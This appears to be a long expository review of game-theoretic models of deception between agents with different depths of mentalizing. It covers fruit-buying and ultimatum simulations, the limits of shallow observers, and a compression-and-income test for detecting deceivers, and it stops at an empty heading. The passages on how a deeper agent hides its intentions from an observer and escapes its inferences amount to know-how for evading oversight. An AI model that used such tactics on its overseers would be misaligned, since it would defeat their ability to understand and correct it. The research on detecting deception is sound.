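Suppose the apple is one step away and the orange is nine, and the buyer values oranges at 10 and apples at nothing. A naive buyer, at DoM(-1), takes the orange, because 10 − 9 is better than 0 − 1. The DoM(0) seller reasons that only someone who values oranges at 9 or more would walk so far, so he charges 9 for an orange. The DoM(1) buyer foresees this and eats the apple she doesn't want. The seller concludes only that apples are worth at least 1 to her. His best prices are then 5.25 for the apple and 4.75 for the orange, and she buys the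 orange.

The DoM(2) seller knows about this trick. He works out that when the apple is so close, a DoM(1) buyer takes it whatever her tastes, so he learns nothing from her choice and charges 5 for each fruit. The DoM(3) buyer knows that he will ignore a short walk to the apple but treat a long walk to the orange as proof that she loves oranges, so she takes the apple too.

| Buyer | Seller | Picks first | Price of the orange | Buyer's total | Seller's income |
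|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoM(-1), step 0 | DoM(0), step 1 | orange | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| DoM(1), step 2 | DoM(0), step 1 | apple | 4.75 | 4.25 | 4.75 |
| DoM(1), step 2 | DoM(2), step 3 | apple | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| DoM(3), step 4 | DoM(2), step 3 | apple | 5 | 4 | 5 |

The sceptical seller understands the buyer's plan perfectly but still earns only 5, because the plan makes every buyer behave alike and he cannot infer her tastes. Averaged over all possible tastes, the seller earns 5.41 from naive buyers with this layout, 4.99 from deceivers he trusts and 5.00 from deceivers he distrusts. Scepticism helps more when the apple is seven steps away, because deceivers' choices still differ. The same three averages are then 5.71, 5.33 and 5.58, so the sceptic recovers about two thirds of what he would lose by trusting deceivers.

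Alon and colleagues found three kinds of manipulation by the DoM(1) buyer. When the fruit she doesn't want is within about two steps, she picks it regardless of her preferences. When the apple is seven steps away, a naive buyer switches to it once she values it at 7, but the DoM(1) buyer waits until about 7.5. If she values apples at 7.3, she therefore takes the orange and gets a discount on the apple later. When both fruits are five steps away and she values the apple at 6, she is about equally likely to take either, although the seller expects her to take the apple almost every time. Her reward covers only fruit, distance and price, with nothing added for hiding information. The deception comes from combining that reward with a model of the seller.

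### What the information measures show

Alon and colleagues measured these effects with two quantities from information theory. The mutual information between the buyer's tastes and her first choice is

$$I(r; a_1) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{P(a_1 \mid r)}{P(a_1)}\right]$$

and measures how much the choice reveals about her tastes. It is zero if buyers with different tastes all choose alike. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

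$$D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \log_2 \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The divergence between the seller's beliefs after and before the buyer's choice measures how much notice he takes of it, so a low value indicates scepticism. A second divergence, between how the buyer actually behaves and how the seller assumes she behaves, measures how badly he has misread her.

For the naive buyer, mutual information between her choice and her tastes is high, especially when the fruits are almost equally far away. In the version without randomness, her choice reveals one bit when the distances are equal, enough to halve the range of possible tastes, and 0.47 bits when the apple is one step away. The DoM(0) seller revises his beliefs after every choice, whatever the layout. With the apple one step away, his beliefs shift by 0.15 bits if she takes it and by 3.3 bits if she walks to the orange.

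The DoM(1) buyer reveals much less in the simulations, particularly when one fruit is close. Without randomness, her choice of the apple one step away reveals nothing. Her behaviour differs greatly from what the DoM(0) seller assumes. The DoM(2) seller hardly changes his beliefs when she takes the closer fruit, and not at all when it is very close. As the apple gets further away, he raises its price after she picks it, but by less than the extra distance. If she picks the more distant fruit, he treats this as very strong evidence that she likes it, because a deceiver would rarely go that far for a fruit she didn't want.

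This limits the DoM(3) buyer to small deceptions in a few layouts, mostly those with the fruits at similar distances. In some of these she reveals slightly less than the DoM(1) buyer. When the apple is between three and seven steps away, she tends to hide more where the DoM(1) buyer hides less, and less where the DoM(1) buyer hides more. The DoM(2) seller's beliefs about her are much more accurate than the DoM(0) seller's beliefs about the DoM(1) buyer. Alon and colleagues conclude that the benefit of deeper reasoning levels off, at least in games like theirs.

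The simplified game suggests why. With the apple one step away, the buyer's choice and the sceptic's prices are already best responses to each other, so neither gains by thinking further. With the apple seven steps away, the value at which the buyer switches to the apple rises from 7 for the naive buyer to 8.38 at DoM(1), 8.89 at DoM(3) and 9.08 at DoM(5), and it never passes 9.2. These shifts are larger than in the simulations, but each is less than 40% of the one before. In the analyst's game, by contrast, each deeper analyst exaggerated by another full unit until reaching the end of the scale. The analyst loses nothing by exaggerating, while the fruit buyer has only two choices and every step she walks lowers her payoff. One round of scepticism therefore accounts for most of the effect in this game, but we can't infer the same for games in which a deceiver can keep inventing new signals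 with little penalty.

### Can a shallow observer ever understand a deeper deceiver?

In the table above, the DoM(0) seller loses because he cannot imagine a buyer who thinks about him. Alon and colleagues (2024) generalize this, arguing that agents with lower DoM are "formally incapable" of accurately inferring the intentions of deeper agents and are therefore doomed to be manipulated. Their argument has five premises.

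1. An agent at DoM(k) has models only of agents at lower levels.
2. A deeper deceiver plans by simulating the observer.
3. To reconstruct her plan, the observer would need a model of someone who is modelling him as he really is.
4. An agent that contained such a model would run into a paradox of self-reference.
5. Bayes' rule only moves probability between possibilities that the observer already considers.

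Under Bayes' rule, a possibility that starts with zero probability stays at zero, however much evidence arrives. In a repeated game about dividing money, Alon and colleagues show a deceiver who throughout the game passes for a player making random offers.

The conclusion is too strong even if all five premises hold, because an observer can reach a true belief without understanding the plan behind an action. If a DoM(1) buyer walks eight steps for an apple, the DoM(0) seller correctly infers that it is worth at least 8 to her. A step 1 listener who believes a double-bluffer's true message is also right. The premises imply that a shallow observer cannot represent a deeper agent's reasoning, but whether this misleads him depends on what the deeper agent does.

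*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, which Alon and colleagues cite for the claim, is also worded more cautiously. It says only that shallower agents "could fail to predict" a more sophisticated opponent. Its remark about self-reference concerns the goal of an agent that would be optimal without any bound, which is much more ambitious than understanding one particular deceiver.

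### How much of the limit comes from building a ladder?

The premise that agents model only lower levels is a decision about how to build the model. Top and colleagues make this explicit in their 2026 logic of lying by writing the limit down as an axiom:

$$B_i^m\, B_j^l\, \bot \qquad \text{for } l \ge m,\; i \ne j$$

The expression B with agent i and order m means "agent i, reasoning at order m, believes that", and ⊥ is a contradiction. Orders in this logic match the common count of steps. The axiom states that when i reasons at order m, i believes that any other agent at order m or higher believes contradictions. Top and colleagues take this to mean that, from i's point of view, no such mind exists. They justify the limit with psychological evidence about working memory and processing speed. On this account, a person who can't follow a deeper reasoner would be short of mental resources,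 without any paradox being involved.

Under the axiom, an agent cannot consider that its opponent might reason as deeply as it does, or more deeply. If two agents both reason at order 1, each thinks the other must be at order 0, so neither considers the true situation possible. This is strange for a theory of people, who often suspect that an opponent is as clever as they are. The problem is easy to miss in the fruit game because buyers and sellers occupy alternate levels, so two equals never meet.

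In this logic, shallow reasoning can also protect the observer. Suppose Ann knows a shop is open and Bob doesn't know whether it is. Ann, at order 1, lies to him by saying, "I believe that the shop is closed." Bob, at order 0, can't think about anyone else's beliefs, so in Top and colleagues' example he ignores a statement about hers and remains as uncertain as before. They also describe an alternative model in which the listener drops only the part of a statement he can't follow. Bob would then hear "the shop is closed" and be fooled. They cite evidence that children who fail at second-order reasoning tend to fall back on first-order reasoning instead of answering at random, which makes the second model more plausible. Whether Bob is fooled therefore depends not only on his depth but also on how he handles a statement he can't process.

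Letting an agent model several lower levels at once solves some of these problems. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's original framework allows this, although Alon and colleagues say that it lets each agent model only the level directly below, as their own fruit game does. Top and colleagues' agents can also be unsure of another agent's order and learn about it from what that agent says. If Ben makes a statement that requires first-order reasoning, an observer at order 2 can rule out the possibility that he is at order 0. Considering several levels protects an observer from over-mentalizing, because a sceptical seller who allows for naive buyers won't interpret every choice as a trick. It doesn't help him with anyone who reasons more deeply than he does, since all the levels he considers are below his own.

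### What self-reference rules out

The argument draws on a real paradox, which Adam Brandenburger and H. Jerome Keisler stated in one sentence: Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong. This leads to a contradiction whether or not Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong. *A Yabloesque paradox in epistemic game theory* (Başkent, 2018) describes it as a two-person version of Russell's paradox about the set of all sets that don't contain themselves. The paradox shows that no model of two people's beliefs can include every belief that they could describe, but it doesn't show that a person can't understand an equal.

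Equally matched players can model each other by looking for beliefs that are consistent with one another, rather than reasoning about each other's minds step by step. Mathematicians call such a solution a fixed point, and Nash equilibrium is the best-known example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) points out that two players can be in equilibrium without an endless series of beliefs about each other's rationality. The entry also reports the objection that it is unclear how players who choose at the same time would come to have the correct beliefs that equilibrium requires.

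Players could learn each other's strategies, but this raises the grain of truth problem. A player who learns by Bayes' rule will come to predict an opponent if he gave the opponent's actual strategy some probability at the start. If the opponent is learning about him in the same way, his list of possible strategies must include the best strategies of players who hold similar lists. For decades, researchers could construct only small lists that met this condition.

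*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) solves the problem for a set that contains every strategy a computer program could follow. It uses a reflective oracle, which a program can query to find out whether a particular program, possibly itself, will output 1 with probability greater than a given number. The oracle answers correctly unless the probability exactly equals that number, in which case it may answer at random.

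This freedom to answer at random removes the contradiction. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program itself will output 1 more than half the time, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If it were going to output 1 more than half the time, the oracle would say yes and it would output 0, and if less than half the time, the oracle would say no and it would output 1. So it must output 1 exactly half the time, with the oracle answering yes or no with equal probability. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) shows that such oracles can find Nash equilibria, and that Nash equilibria can be used to construct oracles of a limited kind.

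With this device, Wyeth and colleagues' set of strategies also contains the best responses of players who don't know which strategy in the set they face. In a repeated game with known rules, players who learn by Bayes' rule eventually play almost as they would in a Nash equilibrium. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) pointed out that ordinary Bayesian players can get stuck on poor strategies when they don't know the rules. Players who occasionally pick a possibility at random and act for a while as if it were true still end up playing nearly the best response.

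Earlier theorems had seemed to rule this out. One shows that if the players' set of strategies meets certain conditions, they cannot always learn to predict each other and also have good responses available. One condition is that for every strategy in the set that involves chance, the set must also contain a deterministic strategy whose moves the chance-based strategy always gives a reasonable probability. The theorem does not apply to the set used by Wyeth and colleagues because it includes a strategy that is certain to eventually do the opposite of each deterministic strategy in the set, which breaks this condition.

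This result undermines the idea that logic prevents an observer from modelling a deceiver who models him, but it is less help in practice. The oracle is only limit-computable: a program can approximate its answers better and better, but there is no general way to tell how close the approximations are. The players must also share the same oracle, and the guarantee applies only in the long run, so it doesn't cover a seller who meets a buyer once. Two players with different amounts of computing time may also still differ in something very like depth of reasoning.

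An observer may also respond well to a deceiver without representing her mind. Alon and colleagues mention work by Yu and others in which an agent learns from experience how best to respond to opponents who reason more deeply. They object that the agent can't tell when an opponent has begun to reason too deeply for it to handle, so it doesn't know when to start learning again. A seller in the fruit game who served many buyers could keep records and find that customers who take a very close apple are no more likely than anyone else to prefer apples. He would then set the same prices as the sceptic. But he would need many sales to buyers whose behaviour stayed the same, and the simulated seller meets his buyer only once.

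Most of the claimed limit therefore comes from the hierarchy of reasoning levels, which by definition lets an agent represent only levels below its own. Self-reference also prevents any finite program from being ready for every possible opponent. Neither limit means that a particular observer must misread a particular deceiver.

### What depth costs

The practical reason to limit the depth of reasoning is the computation it requires. To predict an opponent, an agent must solve the opponent's planning problem, which requires solving the planning problem of each agent the opponent might have in mind, and so on down to the bottom level. Alon and colleagues put the total for a DoM(k) agent at |M|^k planning problems, where |M| is the number of possible models of the other agent, so each extra level multiplies the work by |M|. With ten possible models, that is 10 problems for the DoM(1) buyer,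 100 for the DoM(2) seller and 1,000 for the DoM(3) buyer. The original framework gives the same formula but starts numbering one level lower, so its totals are |M| times higher.

Each of these planning problems may be very hard. Planning a fixed number of moves ahead is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows moderately with the problem's size. Computer scientists know of no fast general method for such problems. With no limit on the number of moves, the problem is undecidable, so no program can solve every case exactly. An ordinary POMDP with no other agents is already this hard, although Alon and colleagues mention PSPACE-hardness as a drawback of deep recursion. Thinking about other minds multiplies the computation by |M| at each step.

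These are worst cases, and small games can be much easier. Alon and colleagues computed the fruit game up to DoM(3), whereas earlier work had generally stopped at DoM(2). Approximations help in larger games. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* replaces the full range of nested beliefs with a random sample and updates the sample at every level. Tracking everyone's beliefs then takes less computation, but the agent still has to compare just as many possible plans.

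A seller who wants to understand a deceptive buyer must do |M| times as much work as she does. To stay ahead of him, the buyer must then do |M| times as much work as he does. In the fruit game she has little reason to do so, because the seller's scepticism leaves her almost nothing more to gain.

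## When does extra depth stop helping, or start to hurt?

The DoM(3) fruit buyer gained almost nothing from her extra depth. In some games, a player can do worse by reasoning more deeply. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (Alon et al., 2024) shows how this can happen in a simulated game about dividing money.

### Twelve rounds of dividing money

In each round of the ultimatum game, a sender has one unit of money and offers a share of it, a, to a receiver. If he accepts, he gets a and she keeps the rest. If he refuses, neither gets anything. The same pair plays 12 rounds. Each player also has a threshold η, the smallest share worth having, so an accepted offer is worth

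$$u_{\text{sender}} = 1 - a - \eta_S, \qquad u_{\text{receiver}} = a - \eta_R$$

Senders have a threshold of 0.1 or 0.5, and receivers have a threshold of 0 or 0.35.

Two kinds of sender are at DoM(-1), meaning they don't reason about the receiver's mind. A random sender picks every offer at random. A threshold sender starts by offering nothing, then raises her offer when the receiver refuses and lowers it when he accepts. The DoM(0) receiver assumes that every sender is one of these two kinds. A DoM(1) sender plans around what the receiver will believe about her. The DoM(2) receiver assumes that every sender is either random or at DoM(1). Alon and colleagues ran each pairing 20 times.

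| Sender | Receiver | What he concludes about her | How he responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold, step 0 | DoM(0), step 1 | Threshold sender (right) | Refuses until the offers rise |
| Random, step 0 | DoM(0), step 1 | Random, after about 2 rounds (right) | Accepts anything above his threshold |
| DoM(1), step 2 | DoM(0), step 1 | Random (wrong) | Accepts poor offers |
| DoM(1), step 2 | DoM(2), step 3 | DoM(1) sender (right) | Bluffs to get better offers |
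| Random, step 0 | DoM(2), step 3 | Random, after about 5 rounds (right) | Takes longer to settle down |
| Threshold, step 0 | DoM(2), step 3 | Random (wrong) | Accepts poor offers |

The DoM(0) receiver does well against the senders he knows about, and he can usually tell from the opening offer which kind he faces. He can push a threshold sender's offers up by refusing them, and if his own threshold is zero, he holds out for half the money. Refusing a random sender has no effect on later offers, so he accepts any offer worth having.

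The DoM(1) sender takes advantage of this by opening with an offer between 0.1 and 0.4. A threshold sender would almost never open that way, because the simulated players choose with very little randomness. She is e²⁰ (nearly 500 million) times more likely to offer nothing than to offer 0.2. The receiver therefore concludes that the sender is random and that refusing is pointless. The DoM(1) sender then cuts her offer to the least he will accept and repeats it. He still believes she is random, because a random sender is as likely to produce a run of identical offers as any other particular sequence.

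The DoM(2) receiver recognises the generous opening as a disguise and bluffs back. If his threshold is zero, he refuses low offers as if it were 0.35. The DoM(1) sender believes the bluff because she takes him for a DoM(0) receiver. Senders with a threshold of 0.5 then improve their offers, while those with a threshold of 0.1 change little because they were already offering enough. Alon and colleagues present this as a win for the deeper player, but the receiver only narrows the sender's lead, and she never has to offer more than 0.4.

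### How the deeper receiver goes wrong

The DoM(2) receiver takes more than twice as long as the DoM(0) receiver to recognise a truly random sender. He expects varied offers from a DoM(1) sender in disguise, so he needs more evidence before he rules out a trick. This is over-mentalizing, but he still reaches the right answer.

Against a threshold sender, he never does. She opens by offering nothing, which a DoM(1) sender posing as random would not do. He therefore concludes that she really is random, the only other possibility he considers, and accepts most of what she offers. She raises her offers only after a refusal, so they stay low. A few refusals would show him that she responds to what he does, but his mistaken belief gives him no reason to refuse.

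He ends up with the same false belief as a DoM(0) receiver fooled by a DoM(1) sender, although nobody has tried to deceive him. He reasons three steps deeper than his opponent, and in the two-place games a player three steps ahead could also lose to a simpler one. A DoM(0) receiver, who reasons two steps less deeply than he does, would have handled this sender easily. *Between Prudence and Paranoia* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023), a pilot version of the study, used shorter games and receivers without thresholds, and gave similar results.

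### Why noise alone does not cause suspicion

Alon and colleagues also ran the game with far more randomness in everyone's choices. A threshold sender is then only about 1.2 times more likely to offer nothing than to offer 0.2, so the DoM(0) receiver learns very little from a single offer and can barely tell one kind of sender from another. He still tends to mistake the DoM(1) sender for a random one, but with less confidence.

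The DoM(2) receiver now makes a different mistake about the random sender. He takes her for a DoM(1) sender with a low threshold who is choosing erratically, but he doesn't suspect that she is pretending to be random. He sees little reason for a planner to make random-looking offers on purpose, because he knows that a DoM(0) receiver could hardly identify anyone in such a noisy game, even without a disguise.

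Alon and colleagues conclude that suspicion requires noise that the receiver sees as intentional. This fits the random sender well but doesn't explain the threshold sender, who misleads the DoM(2) receiver for the whole game even though her offers follow a nearly fixed rule.

They suggest that a similar process may contribute to paranoia. On this view, some people with paranoid beliefs apply theory of mind too deeply rather than lacking it. Their example is a friend who doesn't wave back in the street. The simplest explanation is that he didn't see you. A deeper one is that he saw you and chose to ignore you, and a deeper one still is that he followed you there to upset you by ignoring you.

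This hypothesis comes from simulations, and the study did not test people. Alon and colleagues propose an experiment in which people would play the 12-round game against computerised senders that reason at different depths. They predict that people with high levels of paranoia will reason too deeply about simple senders but do as well as anyone else against deceptive ones.

The simulations support only part of this account. The DoM(2) receiver is suspicious of the random sender, but his suspicion fades after about five rounds. His lasting mistake is to believe that the threshold sender has no plan and cannot be influenced. The paper's summary attributes the losses to false beliefs about trickery, but the clearest loss comes from this mistake, which involves no suspicion of the sender.

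### Is the problem depth, or certainty about the other side's depth?

The DoM(2) receiver already has everything he needs to understand a threshold sender, because his model of the DoM(1) sender includes her model of a DoM(0) receiver, which includes a model of the threshold sender. He goes wrong because he never considers that he might be playing against a threshold sender.

Giving the receiver even a small doubt about this would probably be enough. Suppose offers come in tenths, so a random sender makes each of the 11 possible offers equally often. If a sender opens by offering nothing, the receiver starts out 99% sure that she is random and 1% sure that she is a threshold sender. A threshold sender's offers are almost perfectly predictable, so each later offer that fits her rule multiplies the odds that she is one by about 11. After three such offers, the receiver is 93% sure that he faces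 a threshold sender, and he can start refusing.

Alon and colleagues suggest a remedy of this kind, in which a player expects opponents to reason at a mixture of all lower levels, as in the cognitive hierarchy model. They did not simulate it, and they warn that it would take more computation. In *Theory of Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games*, Alon repeats the warning and leaves matching one's depth to each opponent for future work.

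Two earlier groups had built agents that don't assume in advance how deeply their opponent reasons. Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *Theory of Mind*, gave each agent a prior over all the orders of reasoning below its own, so it had to work out which one it was facing. An order-0 agent tracks how often its opponent makes each choice, without attributing any beliefs to it. An order-1 agent models an order-0 opponent, an order-2 agent allows for orders 0 and 1, and so on up to order 4. Each pair played 512 rounds of hide-and-seek, in which one player wins by matching the other's choice and the other wins by avoiding a match.

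Agents in this game gained on average against every shallower opponent, however large the difference in depth. A prior over all lower levels therefore seems to prevent the kind of loss that the DoM(2) receiver suffered. But the gains became smaller as the difference grew. Devaine and colleagues attribute this to deeper agents having to estimate more unknowns from the same choices, which makes their predictions less accurate.

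De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013), in *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, used a simpler method. Their agents make a separate prediction at each order of reasoning and learn how far to trust it. An agent's confidence in order k, written c_k, starts at zero and changes after each game:

$$c_k \leftarrow \begin{cases} (1-\lambda)\,c_k & \text{if order } k \text{ predicted wrongly} \\ c_k & \text{if a lower order (1 or above) was also right} \\ (1-\lambda)\,c_k + \lambda & \text{if order } k \text{ was right and those lower orders were wrong} \end{cases}$$

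Here λ is the agent's learning speed. The middle line guards against over-mentalizing by keeping an agent from gaining confidence in a deep explanation when a shallower one would have done as well. Agents several orders deeper than their opponents performed about as well as those one order deeper.

The receiver in the ultimatum game therefore goes wrong mostly because he is certain of the sender's depth. But expecting a mixture of depths also has a drawback, because a receiver who thinks simple senders are common will need more evidence before he concludes that a seemingly simple sender is a deceiver. The weight he should give each level depends on how often he will meet it, as it did for the sophisticated players in the D-Day game.

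Agents with a prior over lower orders of reasoning still misjudge opponents of their own order. Devaine and colleagues simulated hide-and-seek between two agents of the same order, 2 or above. Each agent almost always concluded that the other was exactly one order below it, and their predictions of each other were no better than chance.

### Where the gains flatten out

De Weerd and colleagues studied how much each further order helps. An order-k agent in their studies is roughly at step k, because an order-0 agent has no model of another mind. But an order-0 agent does learn from its opponent's past choices, so an order-1 agent can already manipulate it, much as the DoM(0) receiver manipulates the threshold sender.

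The 2013 study used four games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Three were versions of rock–paper–scissors: the ordinary game, one with five moves that each lose to one other move, and one with five moves that each lose to two. The fourth was a bidding game in which each player has tokens numbered 1 to 5 and plays one in each of five rounds, with the higher number winning the round. Agents played the same opponent 20 times in a row in the rock–paper–scissors games and 50 times in the bidding game.

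Order 1 clearly beat order 0, and order 2 clearly beat order 1 in most conditions. Order 3 had only a slight advantage over order 2. In the bidding game, where scores ran from −1 to 1, the order-3 agent averaged more than 0.1 only if its opponent learned nothing. Order 4 had no advantage over order 3 in that game. In ordinary rock–paper–scissors between orders 3 and 4, the agent that learned faster usually won.

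The gains from deeper reasoning flattened even in games with five moves, although De Weerd and colleagues had thought that rock–paper–scissors might limit deep reasoners because it has only three. They trace the small advantage of order 3 to how the order-2 opponent loses confidence. Both agents start with simple play and gradually reason more deeply. Once the order-3 agent plays in a way that the order-2 agent can't model, all of the order-2 agent's predictions fail, so it stops trusting them and returns to simple play. The order-3 agent adjusts to exploit this, but the order-2 agent can understand the adjusted play and starts reasoning more deeply again. The order-2 agent never works out what its opponent is doing, but it changes its behaviour too often for the order-3 agent to exploit it for long.

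The value of depth also depends on how much an agent can learn without it. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2022), in *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations*, tested this with Colored Trails, a game in which players trade coloured chips to cross a board. Two rivals each make an offer to a third player, who accepts the better one or neither. Players score 50 points for reaching their goal, lose 10 for each square they fall short and get 5 for each spare chip. The simulated agents practised for 1,000 games before the game that counted, and the researchers repeated this 5,000 times.

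When the board, chips and goals stayed the same, an agent could learn by trial and error which offers worked. Against an order-0 rival, an order-0 agent gained about 15 points from trading and an order-1 agent gained 16.8, while further depth added nothing. When the board, chips and goals all changed in every game, an agent could learn little from past offers. The order-0 agent then gained nothing, while an order-1 agent gained 22 points against an order-0 rival. In all three environments tested, orders 2 and 3 added further gains when the rival also used theory of mind, but order 4 added no significant gain beyond that.

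Much of the benefit went to the third player. In the unchanging environment, moving both rivals from order 0 to order 2 raised the third player's average gain from 21.4 to 28.1 points, while each rival's gain fell from 15.0 to 14.4. Each rival had to reason more deeply to keep up with the other, and the competition led both to make more generous offers.

The order at which gains flatten varies even between similar games. In *Agent-based models for higher-order theory of mind*, De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2014) found diminishing returns above order 2 in another version of Colored Trails, one order earlier than in the 2022 paper. In *Negotiating with other minds* (De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2017), where negotiators had incomplete information, order 1 helped only a little, but order 2 helped greatly because it let agents consider how their offers communicated what they wanted. In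 these simulations, the large gains end after roughly two or three orders.

### What evolution would favour

A small advantage can still matter over many generations. Devaine and colleagues put their agents' average winnings into the replicator equation, a standard model of natural selection:

$$\dot{x}_k = x_k\left[\Pi_k(x) - \bar{\Pi}(x)\right]$$

Here x_k is the share of the population at order k, Π_k is that order's average payoff and Π̄ is the average payoff across the population. An order's share grows whenever it earns more than the population average, even if the difference is tiny. When the agents only played hide-and-seek, orders 0, 1, 2 and 3 died out in turn and order 4, the highest allowed, took over. Diminishing returns therefore slowed the spread of deeper reasoning in pure competition but did not stop it.

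By contrast, in a cooperative game where two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, agents gained nothing by going beyond order 2. Order-1 agents did best when their partners reasoned more deeply than they did. The population settled into a mixture of orders 1 and 2, and the same happened when cooperative games made up a large enough share of all games. That share could be smaller when each game lasted longer. Order 0 survived only when games lasted a single round.

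Devaine and colleagues propose this as an explanation for limited depth in humans that doesn't depend on the biological burden of a larger brain. It explains why a species might not evolve greater depth, but it doesn't show that greater depth would be useless to a deceiver, who is playing a competitive game.

In *Evolution of theories of mind*, Mohlin (2012) reaches a related result with level-k players, finding that shallower types survive alongside deeper ones under plausible conditions. An earlier draft, *Evolution of Theories of Mind in Strategic Interactions* (Mohlin, 2009), analyzes several kinds of game, mainly with cognitive hierarchy players. When players only need to coordinate, every type above 0 earns the same. In games like Hawk–Dove, where the best response is to be aggressive towards a timid opponent and timid towards an aggressive one, shallow and deep types coexist.

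Depth helps most in what Mohlin calls "Machiavellian games", where the best reply to any strategy is a more devious one. He illustrates this with an experiment on two chimpanzees, Belle and Rock. Belle knew where the food was, and Rock took it whenever she uncovered it. She began sitting on the food until he left, so he learned to push her aside and search there. She then sat further away, and he pretended to wander off before turning back as she reached for it. When the experimenters hid one extra piece of food elsewhere, she led him to that and ran for the main pile. If players in such a game can't see each other's depth, only types deep enough to reach the equilibrium strategy survive.

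This can change when deeper players recognise shallower ones. In a version of the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 200. Both receive the lower number in points, but whoever named it gets 2 more and the other gets 2 less. If they name the same number, both receive it. A type 1 player, who expects a random opponent, names 196. A type 2 player who recognises her names 195, so he gets 197 and she gets 193. When two type 2 players meet, Mohlin assumes that they recognise each other as equals and play the equilibrium, which gives them only 2 each. In a population of mostly deep reasoners, the shallow player does far better than they do because they can rely on her not to undercut them.

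A deceiver usually has good reason to hide how deeply she reasons, so shallow players may not have this protection. When depth is hidden, Mohlin's result favours the deepest types, but he leaves the effort of thinking out of his calculations and notes that including it would help shallower ones. If the gain from each further order of reasoning is as small as de Weerd and colleagues found beyond order 2 or 3, even a modest amount of extra effort could cancel it.

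## Can an observer notice a deceiver whose reasoning it cannot follow?

In the ultimatum game, the DoM(1) sender convinced the DoM(0) receiver that she was making offers at random, then paid him as little as he would accept. He cannot work out her plan because he cannot imagine a sender who thinks about his beliefs. But he can see her offers, and he knows how a random sender behaves. Alon and colleagues built a detector that needs only these two things. They call an agent that uses it an ℵ-IPOMDP, after the Hebrew letter aleph.

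Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AVCORP* that a detector needs more depth than this, because an investigator must model how the deceiver is modelling the investigator. Alon and colleagues answer with the example of a parasite that looks like an ant and enters an ants' nest to steal food. Its looks may fool the guards, but it eats instead of working, and a guard who knows only what ants normally do can notice this. Similarly, they argue, a deceiver who copied another type perfectly would do only what the observer was prepared for, so she must depart from that type at some point to profit at his expense.

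### Why Bayesian updating misses the repeated offers

Suppose the sender offers 0.3 in the first round and 0.1 in each of the other eleven. Her opening offer convinces the receiver that she is random. With 11 equally likely offers, the probability that a random sender produces this exact sequence is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{11}\right)^{12} \approx 3 \times 10^{-13}$$

Every other sequence of 12 offers is just as likely, including the most jumbled one, so the repetition gives the receiver no reason to doubt that she is random.

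Bayesian updating compares the types an observer has in mind, but it cannot show whether any of them is correct, as the survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) points out. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2019) proposed a way to find out in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?*. In their example, an agent watches another agent act five times, and its hypothesis about the other's behaviour gave each action a probability between 10% and 60%. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015) notes that the agent cannot reject the hypothesis outright, because the hypothesis ruled out none of the actions.

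Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's agent instead uses the hypothesis to generate imaginary actions and scores them the same way as the real ones. If the real actions' score is very unusual by comparison, the agent rejects the hypothesis, even if it has no better one, and can then fall back on a default plan. Alon and colleagues use the same logic to detect deceivers, applying two tests to every type the observer can model.

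### The first test: is the behaviour typical?

The simpler version of the first test compares how often the other agent has taken each action with how often a given type would take it. Let F̂(a) be the observed frequency of action a and F(a) the frequency expected from that type. The behaviour is "strongly typical" of the type if, for every action,

$$|\hat{F}(a) - F(a)| \le \delta\, F(a)$$

where δ sets how much deviation the observer tolerates.

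The frequency test works poorly for 12 offers. A random sender uses only about seven or eight of the 11 possible offers in that time. Each unused offer has an observed frequency of zero, which is 100% below the expected frequency, so any δ below 1 would reject nearly every honest random sender. Alon and colleagues let δ change from round to round because short histories are uneven. The test also ignores the order of the offers, which matters for a threshold sender, whose next offer depends on whether the receiver accepted the last one.

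For the ultimatum game they therefore use gzip, a common program for compressing files. Gzip shortens a file by replacing repeated stretches with brief references to earlier ones, so repetitive sequences shrink more than jumbled ones. The test has four steps:

1. For each type he can model, the receiver simulates 200 sequences of offers, adding one offer to each sequence in every round.
2. He compresses each simulated sequence and records its compression ratio, which measures how much it shrank.
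3. He compresses the real sequence of offers.
4. He rules out the type if the real ratio falls outside the range between the δ and 1 − δ percentiles of the simulated ratios.

The real ratio has to fall within the middle 80% of the simulated ratios when δ is 0.1, and within the middle 40% when δ is 0.3. A larger δ therefore makes this version stricter but makes the frequency version more lenient.

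The sequence of one 0.3 and eleven 0.1s contains only two different offers. A random sender would use two or fewer different offers in about one game in 14 million, so all 200 simulated sequences will almost certainly be more varied. This is consistent with the Bayesian calculation, which used the probability of this exact sequence, because the receiver is now considering the probability that a random sender produces any sequence this repetitive.

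### The second test: is the income as expected?

A sender could pass the first test with offers that are varied but always low. The second test therefore checks the receiver's income. He simulates 200 games against each type, using his own way of responding to offers, and adds up what he would have earned by that round. He then rules out the type unless his real income satisfies

$$q_\omega \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{t} r_i \;\le\; q_{1-\omega}$$

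where r_i is his reward in round i and q_ω is the ω percentile of the simulated totals. As with δ in the gzip test, a larger ω means a narrower range.

A rough calculation shows how much a deceiver would have to offer under this test. If the receiver accepts every offer, a random sender will give him 6 units on average over 12 rounds, and between 4.6 and 7.4 in about 80% of games. A sender who offers 0.3 once and 0.1 eleven times gives him only 1.4. To finish inside the range with ω at 0.1, she would need to average at least about 0.38 per offer.

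### From alarm to refusal

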